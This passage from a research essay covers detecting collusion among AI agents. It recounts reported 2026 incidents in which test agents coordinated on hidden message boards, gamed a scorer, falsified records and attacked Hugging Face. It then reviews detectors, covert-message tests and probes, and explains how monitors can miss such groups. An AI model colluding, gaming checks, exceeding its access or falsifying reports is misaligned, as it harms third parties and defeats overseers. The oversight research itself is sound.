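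Turbines required the most complex decisions, and the turbine conspiracy was the most centralised. The switchgear and transformer conspiracies had looser structures with two tiers. Economic theory suggests the opposite pattern for legal organisations, which should handle complex work best when they are decentralised and routine work best when they are hierarchical.

Being central to a conspiracy raised the chance of a guilty verdict most, followed by taking part in a decentralised one. Top executives were at greater risk in the centralised turbine conspiracy. These results come from three conspiracies in one industry, all of which the authorities uncovered, so they don't show which kind of conspiracy was more likely to stay hidden.

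They do suggest that an overseer shouldn't expect every ring to be a clique. A ring can depend on a few central members, and the working definition of collusion allows for this by counting messages passed through an intermediary.

In the peer-review experiments, reviewers who bid for more of each other's papers get more of them, but also form a denser group. Camouflage can also reduce what the ring gains, because each reviewer can take only a limited number of papers, and a bid for an outsider's paper may fill one of those places. Fake accounts on a shopping site have no such limit, so they can review a bestseller without giving up a fake review.

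Agents may resemble either group. Innocent work leaves less room for harmful work if each agent can take only a few tasks at a time, but this tradeoff may almost disappear if an operator can start more copies cheaply. Agents could also keep collusion secret more easily than people do, because copies of one model may need little discussion to settle on the same plan.

A detector can be useful even if it never catches a ring, as long as rings must do less harm to stay below its threshold. This is why FRAUDAR's limit on undetected reviews is valuable. An overseer could estimate a similar limit for an agent log by planting artificial rings of different sizes, finding the largest ones the detector misses, and calculating how much damage they could do. Jecmen and colleagues' experiments provide a template for this.

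Competition authorities also exploit distrust inside a cartel. The first member to confess can escape punishment, as the truck maker MAN did when it revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents, under which the first agent to report a collusive pattern and hand over its records avoids sanctions. This could produce evidence that participation graphs don't contain, but it depends on the agents caring about the sanctions and having different interests. Copies that share one goal might have no reason to report each other.

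## Recorded collusion by AI agents and what its graph looks like

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on another company, and none of them reported the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. This attack and an earlier incident on a German-language wiki left records detailed enough to show what collusion among AI agents looks like as a graph.

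### The July attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But the developers estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the intended flaw can't be used to obtain the flag. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied their software packages.

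Wijk and colleagues, from the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three hours after the group's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to produce flags without solving their tasks. They put most of their effort into fooling an automated scorer, because they wrongly believed that OpenAI was using one to read their transcripts and reject such flags.

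On 11 July, hundreds of the agents started attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. After one agent showed that an attack was possible, the share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

An agent called PHASEONE[big] had organised much of the earlier work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents often passed on parts of the work they received, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. But other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. Ranking agents by how many orders they gave would probably have put a different agent at the top on 9 July than on 11 July.

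Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. A definition of collusion that requires every colluder to gain, such as the one based on utilities, might exclude these volunteers.

The investigators acknowledge that their figures are weaker because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify most of the material. They found errors in its work and could check only part of it. The same model had also taken part in the incident.

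### How OpenAI found out

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym agents that were using an earlier message board on the same server, and decided that the test could continue. A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed the server. This time staff found that agents had taken control of the server. Staff replaced it, which erased the old board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

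OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the leaders in charge of incident response did not at that point understand the significance of the communication between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had breached its systems. OpenAI linked the breach to the agents only on 20 July, while investigating a third alert about unusual activity on its network. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them because of the breach.

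Every step in this chain depended on ordinary security monitoring or on the victim. Nobody found the group by looking at which agents worked together, and a graph of the agents' assigned tasks could not have revealed it.

### Two graphs of the same agents

The two graphs below are inferences from the published figures. Wijk and colleagues did not draw them.

In the first graph, each agent is tied to the test run that OpenAI assigned to it. Every run had one agent, so the projection has about 1,200 nodes and no ties. None of the methods described so far can detect a collusive group in it. Every test for unusual overlap gives a p-value of 1 because no two agents share a task. Modularity is undefined because its formula divides by the number of ties, and no two agents have a partner in common.

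In the second graph, each agent has a tie to every location on the package server where it read or wrote something. The message board is one such location.

| | Assigned tasks | Shared resources |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the busiest node | 1 | About 1,200 |
| Ties among the 1,200 agents | 0 | 719,400 |

The graph of assigned tasks would look slightly different if the overseer counted each benchmark question as a task, instead of each run. OpenAI gave some questions to more than one agent, so those agents would then have ties. PHASEONE[big], for example, had the same question as the agent that founded the board. These ties would come from OpenAI's test plan, but they would still be relevant to the collusion, because agents with the same question sought each other out on the board and formed teams. The founder passed its notes to PHASEONE[big] because they shared a question.

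A person looking at the second graph would easily see the hub, but several standard corrections would hide it. Newman's weighting gives each pair of agents on the board a tie of only 1/1,199. FRAUDAR's weighting discounts popular items, so a tie to the board would weigh 0.14, compared with 0.37 for a tie to a location that ten agents used. Both corrections rest on the assumption that very popular items are uninformative, which fails here because the colluding agents used the most popular item, the board, as their channel.

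The overseer also has to choose how finely to divide the server. If the whole server is one node, it ties together all the agents that downloaded a package. With 20,000 agents, that makes about 200 million ties, and the 719,400 ties among the board's users are only 0.36% of them.

It would be better for the overseer to draw a directed tie from one agent to another whenever the second reads something the first wrote. Agents that work in isolation should have no such ties, so the overseer wouldn't need a null model to decide how many are too many. Some innocent ties would remain, because a package server may keep a copy of a file that one agent downloads and send it to the next agent that requests it. The overseer could remove most of these by ignoring files that came from outside the company.

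This rule depends on knowing which agent wrote what. Until early July, many agents shared one login for the server, so a log organised by account would have shown them as a single user. Wijk and colleagues had to search the transcripts afterwards to match messages to agents. In a sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced each one, and probably identified the agent behind another six.

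A third graph could use the messages. About 25,000 were addressed to a particular agent, and ties based on them would show who gave orders and who took them. The names would not be fully reliable, since anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another, which set off an action that nobody had intended. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. An overseer would face the same identity problem, and the agents' solution resembles the identifiers that standards bodies are still discussing.

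### The wiki incident

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reported the earlier incident in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026. The report describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them on a public German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

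The agents were doing timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They first posted on the wiki on 24 May, starting with lists of useful links. From 16 June they messaged each other directly, asking for answers and pooling results. Activity stopped abruptly after 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.

A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and spent weeks deleting them by hand. Visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI began on 21 June, a day before the agents stopped, and collusion.wiki infers that OpenAI had found the board and intervened. The public learned of the posts in September, more than three months after the first one, although the pages were public.

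The researchers believe that these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers could see what the agents wrote but not their private reasoning, so they had to infer why the agents wrote it. The wiki records edits but not which agents read them, so a graph of the edits would omit any agent that copied an answer without posting anything.

### A test that could only find collusion

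The researchers released data on 14,591 edits to 4,579 pages, made under 3,103 names. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Shariq Murtuza used the data to test whether the agents' edits were coordinated.

Murtuza's test takes pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours and counts how many have two different authors. It then shuffles the authors' names among the edits 2,000 times, recounting after each shuffle. If agents were coordinating, the real count should be higher than the shuffled ones.

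The first version gave a p-value of 0.0005, but that result was guaranteed because the program had already removed every pair of edits by the same author. The p-value is therefore not evidence of coordination.

Suppose a page has three edits in one day, by A, then B, then A again. The edits form three pairs, two of which have different authors. Murtuza's program would keep only those two pairs and then shuffle the names. Both pairs still have different authors if B's name lands on the middle edit, but only one does if it lands on the first or last, so no shuffle can produce more different-author pairs than the real data. When the program keeps all three pairs, exactly two have different authors wherever B's name lands, so this page offers no evidence either way.

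In the full data, all 2,286,667 selected pairs had different authors. Murtuza discovered the mistake because this count was identical to the total number of pairs. The p-value of 0.0005 was simply the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

The corrected test keeps all pairs, including those with the same author, and checks whether the number with different authors is unusually low or unusually high. It excludes eight very busy pages and every agent with fewer than five edits, leaving 606 agents. Of the 27,162 remaining pairs, 24,052 (88.6%) had different authors, significantly fewer than in the shuffled data (p = 0.001, again the smallest possible value). Agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on.

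Murtuza's result went in the same direction with other cut-offs for the number of edits. The share of pairs with different authors was 94.4% when the test included agents with a single edit, and 78.7% when it included only agents with at least ten.

The test had almost no chance of finding coordination, so Murtuza warns against taking this result to mean that the agents weren't colluding. If 606 agents are about equally active, two edits picked at random have different authors 99.8% of the time, so coordination could raise that share by only 0.2 percentage points. Any agent that builds up its own page lowers the share. A fairer test would check whether particular agents keep following one another from page to page, but the average name made only 4.4 edits, which is too few to test most pairs.

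### Eight busy pages

Adding the eight excluded pages back increases the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Those eight pages, only 0.3% of all pages, supply 95% of the pairs. They include general pages that almost every visitor edits, such as a welcome page with 2,327 edits by 342 agents. Tasks with very many participants cause the same problem in the agent log.

Murtuza first deleted these pages from the whole analysis but later decided that this was a mistake. The welcome page was almost certainly the wiki's front page, which the agents repeatedly defaced and the moderator restored at least nine times. Murtuza then left the eight pages out of the test on pairs but kept them for everything else.

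That is sensible for this test but would be risky as a general rule, because an overseer who applied it to the July incident would exclude the message board. Someone should read what is on a hub before removing it.

### What the text of the edits added

Murtuza also labelled individual edits, using 13,692 that remained after processing. An edit could have several labels.

| Label | Share of edits |
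|---|---|
| A different agent made the previous edit to the page, less than 24 hours earlier | 61.9% |
| The text resembles agents passing on information | 31.6% |
| The edit came within a week after a deletion of the page | 3.0% |
| The edit recreated a page that the moderator had deleted | 0.45% |

Assigning the first label requires only a record of who edited what, much like a participation log, while assigning the second requires the text. Of the edits with the first label, 37% also had the second, compared with about 23% of edits without it. Recent activity by another agent was therefore only a weak hint that an edit contained communication.

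The agents' communication was hard to find because they used their own vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort" and numbers for the rounds of their task. Murtuza's first search, for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply", matched only 33 edits. A search for the agents' own terms matched 4,320. Murtuza checked a sample of 132 of these matches, and each contained at least one of the more distinctive terms. This makes accidental matches unlikely, but it doesn't show that every matching edit helped an agent cheat.

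Murtuza then grouped the agents by their behaviour. The larger group communicated more, while the smaller group made far more edits and was much more central in the network linking agents who edited the same pages. An overseer who investigated the most central agents first would have started with the heaviest editors rather than the agents who communicated more.

Mistakes in preparing the data hid some of this behaviour. The deletion and edit files used different formats for page names, so at first none of the 5,217 deletions matched a page with edits. After Murtuza fixed the names, 3,969 did. In an agent log, a similar mismatch between the names in two systems could hide a ring without producing an error message.

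Pages had on average 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before (p-value about 10⁻¹⁰⁷). Murtuza takes the drop to mean that deletions discouraged the agents. That may be right, but a moderator is likely to delete pages that agents have recently been using, and a burst of editing would normally die down anyway. The agents also left the wiki in late June. Comparing deleted pages with equally active pages that the moderator hadn't reached yet would help separate these explanations.

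The data also link 62 edits to the specific deletions they undid. One moderator had made all the deletions, and agents under 53 different names made the edits, mostly one each. Murtuza points out that this isn't evidence of agents colluding with each other in the usual sense. Some of the agents may not even have known about the deletion, because agents with the same research question could have chosen the same page title independently.

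### Saboteurs choosing their reviewers

Neither incident shows whether agents would seek out particular partners if they had a choice. A 2025 experiment, *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, comes closer to testing this. Agents wrote code and asked other agents to review it, and some had an incentive to get code with a hidden backdoor approved. The simulation ran for ten rounds from each of 90 random starting points.

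Six of the seven models tested submitted impaired code in 35% to 76% of attempts. GPT-5 largely refused, submitting impaired code in at most 10%. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families also sent 29% to 39% of their review requests to fellow saboteurs, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Unlike a scheduler's assignments, review requests reflect the agents' own choices. But a preference of this size would be hard to see in one agent's record, because over ten rounds a saboteur would choose another saboteur about three times instead of two. If the true rate is 34% and the overseer already knows who the saboteurs are, the overseer needs about 60 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the 5% significance level. An overseer who doesn't know who they are has to test many possible groups and needs far more data.

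The preference could also arise without any agreement. An agent that learns which reviewers approve its code most easily has a reason to go back to them, even if it is honest and only trying to finish quickly.

### Detectors for teams of agents

Several research groups have built detectors for misbehaving agents in a graph of messages. Two of these detectors use graph neural networks, the family of methods that includes GraphSAGE.

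Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the network in *G-Safeguard* on simulated conversations in which they had assigned some agents to be attackers. The attackers spread misinformation, used tools maliciously or passed on false memories. Because the researchers knew which agents were attackers, the network could learn from labelled examples. In one test, they trained it on groups of eight agents and applied it to groups of 20 to 80. In groups of 65, it reduced the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers after three rounds from 51% to 12%.

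Zhou, Wang and Yang use no labels in *GUARDIAN*. Their network learns to reconstruct the agents' messages and ties, and removes the agent whose behaviour it reconstructs worst. They tested it mainly on groups of four agents answering benchmark questions, with errors that arose naturally or that the researchers had inserted. Between 8% and 31% of the agents it removed had done nothing wrong.

That error rate would be much higher in a real log. If 20% of a detector's removals are mistaken when one agent in four is faulty, about 89% would be mistaken when only one agent in a hundred is faulty.

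Unlike those two networks, *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) was designed to detect collusion, and it uses community detection instead of a trained network. It first classifies each message as supporting another agent, questioning it or just giving information. It then searches the supportive ties for close-knit groups and gives a group a higher score if its members also attack outsiders. Finally, it asks suspected agents trick questions designed to expose malicious ones, and cuts off those that fail. Tao and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 88%. By default, two of the five agents in their tests were attackers, so there were far fewer innocent agents to mistake for colluders than there would be in a company's log.

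All three systems analyze the text of messages in a conversation that the researchers set up. In the 2026 incidents, the agents had no official conversation to monitor. A detector attached to each agent's assigned work would have shown agents working alone, so the overseer would first have had to discover the message board.

### Agents and corrupt officials

The groups in the two incidents look very different from those in the corruption data.

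| | Brazil and Spain | Hugging Face attack | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Typically about 7 people per scandal, 64 at most | About 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack | 3,103 names |
| Period | About 30 years | About five days | Six weeks |
| Repetition | About 1.2 scandals per person | One assigned task per agent | About 4 edits per name |

The difference in size is so large that the corruption data are no guide to how big a group of agents might be. An exponential distribution with a characteristic size of seven would give a group of 700 a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, effectively zero. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that big schemes are rare because they are hard to manage and hide. The agents on the message board did have trouble managing theirs, sometimes duplicating or overwriting each other's work, but hundreds more still joined.

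Counting the agents as separate participants also exaggerates the difference. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, and all belonged to the same company. An overseer who used models as nodes would count two participants in the July attack.

How fast a group grows matters more for an overseer. The Brazilian network took 28 years to reach 404 people, while the message board attracted three times as many agents in less than a week. An overseer who analysed the log once a month would have found the July group only after the attack had ended.

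Prates and colleagues suspect that corrupt officials avoided old partners to keep their dealings secret, whereas the agents welcomed anyone who found their board. The agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but seldom how to avoid being noticed by people. In both incidents, they continued for weeks or days where staff or the public could have seen them.

Even so, an overseer can't assume the agents' own records are accurate. At least 20% of the agents in the July transcripts showed an interest in altering them, mostly to fool a scorer they imagined. About 7% managed to falsify the record of what they had done. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

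The July agents also don't meet the definition of a ring, because each had a single task and most stopped running within days. Their method did recur, however. After OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, agents had a new one by 8 July. OpenAI notes that the internal model had been in training while earlier boards existed, which may have taught it to look for them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain control.

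A graph of individual agents would not show repeated collusion of this kind, because no two agents meet more than once. An overseer would have a better chance of seeing it in a graph that links models to the places where their agents leave information, since the models and those places outlast any single run.

### Rarer, less labelled and more adaptive?

The 2026 incidents support only part of the objection to borrowing methods from corruption research, which is that collusion by AI agents is rarer than corruption, has fewer labelled examples and changes faster.

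Known incidents are few compared with the 437 scandals on the Spanish list, but the number known depends on how hard people look. Within hours of the wiki report, an independent researcher had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and phrases that the wiki's agents used. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he and other volunteers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most finds were only a few posts, and many remained unconfirmed.

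Participation within an incident can also be common. If OpenAI launched between 20,000 and 90,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were between 1% and 6% of them. For comparison, 1.3% of the Brazilian legislators in Colliri and Zhao's network had been convicted of or arrested for financial crimes. The July figure is probably too high for ordinary work, because it comes from a test that gave many agents impossible tasks. No comparable figure exists for ordinary work, so calling collusion "rare" is a guess.

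The July incident is in one respect better labelled than any corruption scandal, because Wijk and colleagues could read what most of the participants did and thought, while the corruption lists depend on press reports. But producing those labels took about $400,000 worth of computing, the investigators' time, and the cooperation of the company involved. For the wiki, outsiders have only the posts, and volunteers couldn't link most of the other sites to any company.

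Both collections also lack innocent agents. The wiki release contains only posts that the researchers attributed to AI agents, apart from the moderator's deletions. OpenAI selected most of the July transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. A detector trained on either collection would therefore have the same gap as one trained on the corruption lists. The July transcripts do include about 500 agents that used the board without joining the attack. They could help an overseer study which agents join and why.

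The evidence that agents adapt quickly is much stronger. One wiki agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and saved a backup under a title beginning with ZZZ. On the July board, agents invented signatures, personal mailboxes and rules for sharing equipment within five days. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the wiki researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had tried many venues and approaches.

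People adapt too, as the Quebec paving firms did when police began investigating them, and the corruption lists record too little about tactics for a direct comparison. Agents can also be predictable. Two of them invented the mailbox separately, and nearly every message on the July board began with the same two letters. The volunteers found new sites because the agents kept reusing names and phrases. These habits helped investigators who already knew what to search for, but a detector that relied on them would probably miss the next group if that group used a different model or wrote somewhere else.

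## From a flagged group to a finding of collusion

Suppose an overseer scores 10,000 groups of agents, 10 of which are colluding. The detector catches 80% of the colluding groups and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 8 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, so only about 7% of the flags are correct. Most flags are wrong because innocent groups far outnumber colluding ones, just as innocent pairs did.

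For half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent group in 1,250. To show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is that low, the overseer would have to run it on about 3,750 groups known to be innocent and get no false alarms.

One ring can also produce many flags. A ring of five contains 15 smaller groups of three or four agents, and a detector that flags the whole ring may flag most of those too. The overseer should merge flags that share most of their members before counting them. Otherwise, eight correct flags might all refer to a single ring.

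### How many flags to follow up

If investigators can examine 20 groups a month, the overseer can send them the 20 with the highest scores. To estimate the benefit, suppose that innocent groups' scores follow a normal distribution and that colluding groups' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 3.17 standard deviations, which reproduces the 80% and 1% above.

| Groups examined | Rings found, on average | Share of cases that are right | Chance that the last case is right |
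|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 46% | 17% |
| 20 | 5.7 | 29% | 8% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 14% | 3% |
| 108 | 8.0 | 7% | 1% |

Going from 20 cases to 108 takes 88 more investigations and finds about two more rings. The last column is the most useful for deciding where to stop. If an investigation costs $500 and stopping a ring saves $20,000, a case is worth investigating when the chance that it is a real ring is above 2.5%, so the overseer should stop after about 50 cases. Real scores probably include more innocent groups with extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, which would make the results in every row worse.

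A fixed quota produces 20 cases even in a month without collusion, so the overseer also needs a minimum score. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, bases this score on an acceptable false-alarm rate. The overseer runs the detector on control episodes without collusion and picks the score that only, say, 1% of them exceed.

Such a threshold may give a different false-alarm rate when the work changes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* set a threshold for 1% false alarms on each of two tasks and applied each threshold to the other task, where the false-alarm rates were 2.5% and 4.0%. At 4%, the detector in the example would wrongly flag 400 groups instead of 100. Resetting the threshold on honest traffic from the new task corrects the rate and needs no examples of collusion. But an overseer who is still looking for rings can't be sure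 which traffic is honest, and any ring in the calibration data will raise the threshold.

### Evaluating a detector without known rings

An overseer who has never caught a ring can plant artificial ones in a copy of the log, as in the peer-review experiments, and count how many reach the top 20. This tests the detector against a realistic background, but only on the kinds of ring the overseer thought to plant. Someone who planted five-agent rings in OpenAI's task records before July 2026 would have learned nothing about the detector's chances of finding 1,200 agents on a message board.

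Investigators' results give a more direct measure. If they confirm 6 of the top 20 cases, the precision among those cases is 30%. With so few cases, the long-run figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The estimate also depends on whether the investigators judged each case correctly.

Precision among the top cases doesn't measure how many rings the detector missed. When few rings remain, a random sample of the other groups is unlikely to include any. If there are four among 9,980 groups, for example, a sample of 300 has less than one chance in eight of including at least one. Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off would help find near misses, but not rings that the detector scores as ordinary.

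Once investigators have confirmed some rings, the overseer can train a classifier to separate those rings from all other groups, treating the others as unlabelled rather than innocent. This is called learning from positive and unlabelled data. Suppose investigators have confirmed a random 20% of all rings. If the classifier gives a group a 10% chance of being a *confirmed* ring, its chance of being a ring, confirmed or not, is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%.

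The overseer seldom knows the 20% figure. Ranking the groups doesn't require it, but does require investigators to be equally likely to confirm every kind of ring. They usually won't be, because they confirm rings that an earlier detector flagged or that did visible damage, and a classifier trained on those will rank similar rings higher. The press-based corruption lists have a similar bias. Here, 20% would also mean only two confirmed rings, which is far too few to train on.

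### Measuring harm with regret

A finding of collusion requires evidence of harm, which a participation log doesn't contain. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures harm by comparing what agents did with what they could have done. This comparison requires a record of the agents' choices, a formula that scores those choices for the whole team and for each agent, and a list of the suspected members, which a flag can supply.

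Their measures work as follows:

- **Overall regret** is the best score that the team could have reached minus the score it did reach.
- **An agent's regret** is the most that it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned.
- **Coalition advantage** is the average regret of the outsiders minus the average regret of the suspected group.

Suppose four agents divide up a list of jobs. A and B each have a regret of 1, while C has 4 and D has 6, an average of 5. The coalition advantage is 5 − 1 = 4, so A and B did much better than C and D.

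An investigator needs to measure both overall regret and coalition advantage. In a simulated hospital, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies could favour themselves while overall regret stayed normal. Groups told to sabotage the hospital to their own detriment raised overall regret, but coalition advantage alone would have made them look like victims.

In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and repeated this with 19 models. A language model rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and its ratings were 0.51 higher on average with the channel than without it (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval (−0.52 to 1.19) includes zero, so the experiment showed a reliable change in the agents' messages but not in their actions.

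They also report that coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models (58%), and they treat this rise as action-based collusion. Chance alone would produce a rise in nine or ten. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a significant rise over 50 runs, but they had picked it because its first result was high.

Some agents that were told to collude made plans but didn't carry them out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct gained little even when they could choose first, and they passed up better choices that were open to them. An investigator who read only the messages would have accused these agents of harm they didn't do.

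Regret also has limitations. Many real jobs have no formula for the best possible result, and the experiments cover single decisions rather than long projects whose damage appears later. High regret can also come from incompetence rather than collusion. In the private-channel experiment, the channel gave two agents both secrecy and more opportunity to coordinate, and the design can't separate the two effects.

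### Testing for hidden messages

Investigators may also want to know whether A and B exchange information that nobody else can read. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests for this by rewording a message from A and comparing how B and an outsider react. If the message contains a code that depends on its exact wording, rewording it should change what B does but not what the outsider does, because the outsider never knew the code.

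The test needs the prompts that B received and a way to run B's model on them again:

1. Take a message from A to B and have a language model reword it without changing its meaning.
2. Run B several times on the original prompt and several times on the reworded one, and record its actions.
3. Do the same with an outsider, which is a fresh copy of B's model with B's role and the public history but without B's private instructions, messages and notes.
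4. For each of the two, measure how far its mix of actions shifted, and subtract the shift that randomness alone would produce.
5. Subtract the outsider's shift from B's.

The shift is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each action. If B holds its price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% after the reworded one, and otherwise lowers it, the shift is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6.

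Denamganaï tried the test in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. In some markets, seller A began a message with S to tell seller B to hold its price, or with L to tell B to lower it. The gap between B and the outsider averaged 0.59 with this code (95% interval 0.41 to 0.75). It was close to zero when nobody colluded, when A and B shared a bonus but had no code, and when A openly announced its intentions.

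Reading the messages worked much worse. A language model that read every seller's messages wrongly flagged 9 of the 10 markets without collusion, flagged only 6 of the 10 markets with the code alone, and never named A and B.

The test misses a code carried by a message's topic, because rewording doesn't change the topic. It also misses collusion that needs no code. If A and B run on the same model and their convention is part of that model, the outsider will know it too, and the gap will shrink. Two honest agents that have developed a private shorthand could also produce a gap, so investigators would still need separate evidence of harm.

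The experiment was an easy case because a script wrote A's messages, B had explicit instructions to follow the code, and neither agent expected the test. It shows that the method can detect a code that a partner follows, but not that it would detect one that agents invented themselves.

### Probes that read activations

A company that runs its own models can also look inside them. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. Rose and colleagues built a group detector from probes in four steps:

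1. Run committees of four agents that vote on a decision, and in half of the runs tell some members to collude.
2. Train a probe to separate the colluders' activations from those of the honest agents.
3. Use the probe to give every agent in a new group a score.
4. Combine the scores, for instance by taking the highest one, or by subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest.

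The detectors separated colluding committees from honest ones perfectly (AUC 1.00). They did almost as well on blackjack games in which one player hid the card count in its table talk. On six other kinds of task, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Even that could be useful as a second stage. Of the 108 groups flagged earlier, the probe would flag about 3 of the 8 colluding ones and 1 of the 100 innocent ones, so three-quarters of the remaining flags would be right. But those six kinds of task included only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even with no false alarms in 36 runs, the true rate could be as high as 8%, and then only 3 of 11 flags would be right.

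*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* gives further reasons for doubt. In the original tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The published probe did no better than guessing (AUC 0.46) at telling colluders from agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A better probe separated them perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the model's input. An overseer who relied on such a probe could accuse an agent that had refused to collude.

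Two other features of the tests made probes look better than they were:

- **Scoring after the vote.** A rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option has an AUC of 0.990 after the vote and finds nothing before it. A fair test scores every attempt before the outcome is known.
- **Comparing probes with monitors that read the public discussion.** In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's option in public before the vote, so those monitors had little to find.

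The critique also reports a probe trained on agents that all received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. This probe partly detected the decision itself, with an AUC of 0.73 after the instruction was removed. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 45% of attempts, and its worst false alarms were honest agents that coordinated in private. That is a serious problem for a second stage, because the innocent groups that a graph flags are likely to be close teams.

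Nobody told the agents in the July incident to collude, so it matters whether probes can detect collusion that arises without instructions. Both studies tested this in a game where two agents check each other's code. The rules let an agent accept the other's work only after reading its complete log, but the message channel is too small to carry the log, and many agents accept the work anyway. Three of Rose and colleagues' five methods did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUC of 0.73. The critique's probe scored 0.50, while a simple classifier using the words in the messages reached 0.89.

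That last figure is a good reason to read the messages first. It seems to conflict with Rose and colleagues' finding that the agents almost never mentioned the coordination. But Rose and colleagues looked in the agents' stated reasons and private reflections, and agents may reveal more in the messages they send each other.

Probes need access to the activations of every agent they score. As Ghanem points out, one organisation can't access the activations of another's models, so probes can't help with a group that spans several companies.

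### Separating A and B

Suppose the graph flags agents A and B, who review each other's code. Investigators insert faults into the agents' code and find that A and B approve 60% of the faults in each other's work, while other pairs approve about 10%. The overseer now wants to know what happens if A and B work with different partners.

The overseer should choose at random which jobs A and B do together and which they do with others. If the overseer just split them up, their record might improve even if they were innocent, because a pair picked for an unusually bad record will often do better next time. With 40 faults in each condition, the difference between rates of 60% and 10% would be obvious. Telling 20% from 10% would take about 200 faults in each condition.

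| Result | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B approve faults only when they work together | The harm depends on this partnership, as it would in a ring | They trust each other too much, or have the same blind spots |
| A approves faults with every partner, but B doesn't | The behaviour belongs to A | A colluded with B and has kept the habit |
| A and B both approve faults with every partner | Both are poor reviewers, or both have kept a habit | The job rewards approval, whoever does it |
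| The new partners start approving faults too | The behaviour is spreading | The new partners are responding to the same rewards |
| Nobody approves faults, even when A and B work together | The earlier harm came from particular jobs | A and B have noticed the test |

The first result is the strongest evidence against A and B, but it doesn't prove they have an agreement. Investigators could follow it up with the partner-outsider test or the comparison between isolated copies described earlier. If A and B started finding ways to work together again, for example by declining jobs with other partners, that would be even stronger evidence.

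The second result does not clear the pair, even though A misbehaves without B. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) shows why, using the same code-checking game. Cahyono let pairs of agents develop a habit of accepting each other's unverified work, saved their histories, and restarted each history under different conditions. The experiment covered three models, with 15 histories for each.

In one condition, Cahyono stopped the rewards and replaced one agent with a fresh copy that had no memory of the game. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the fresh copy never did. An agent's bad record with other partners could therefore be left over from colluding with an earlier partner.

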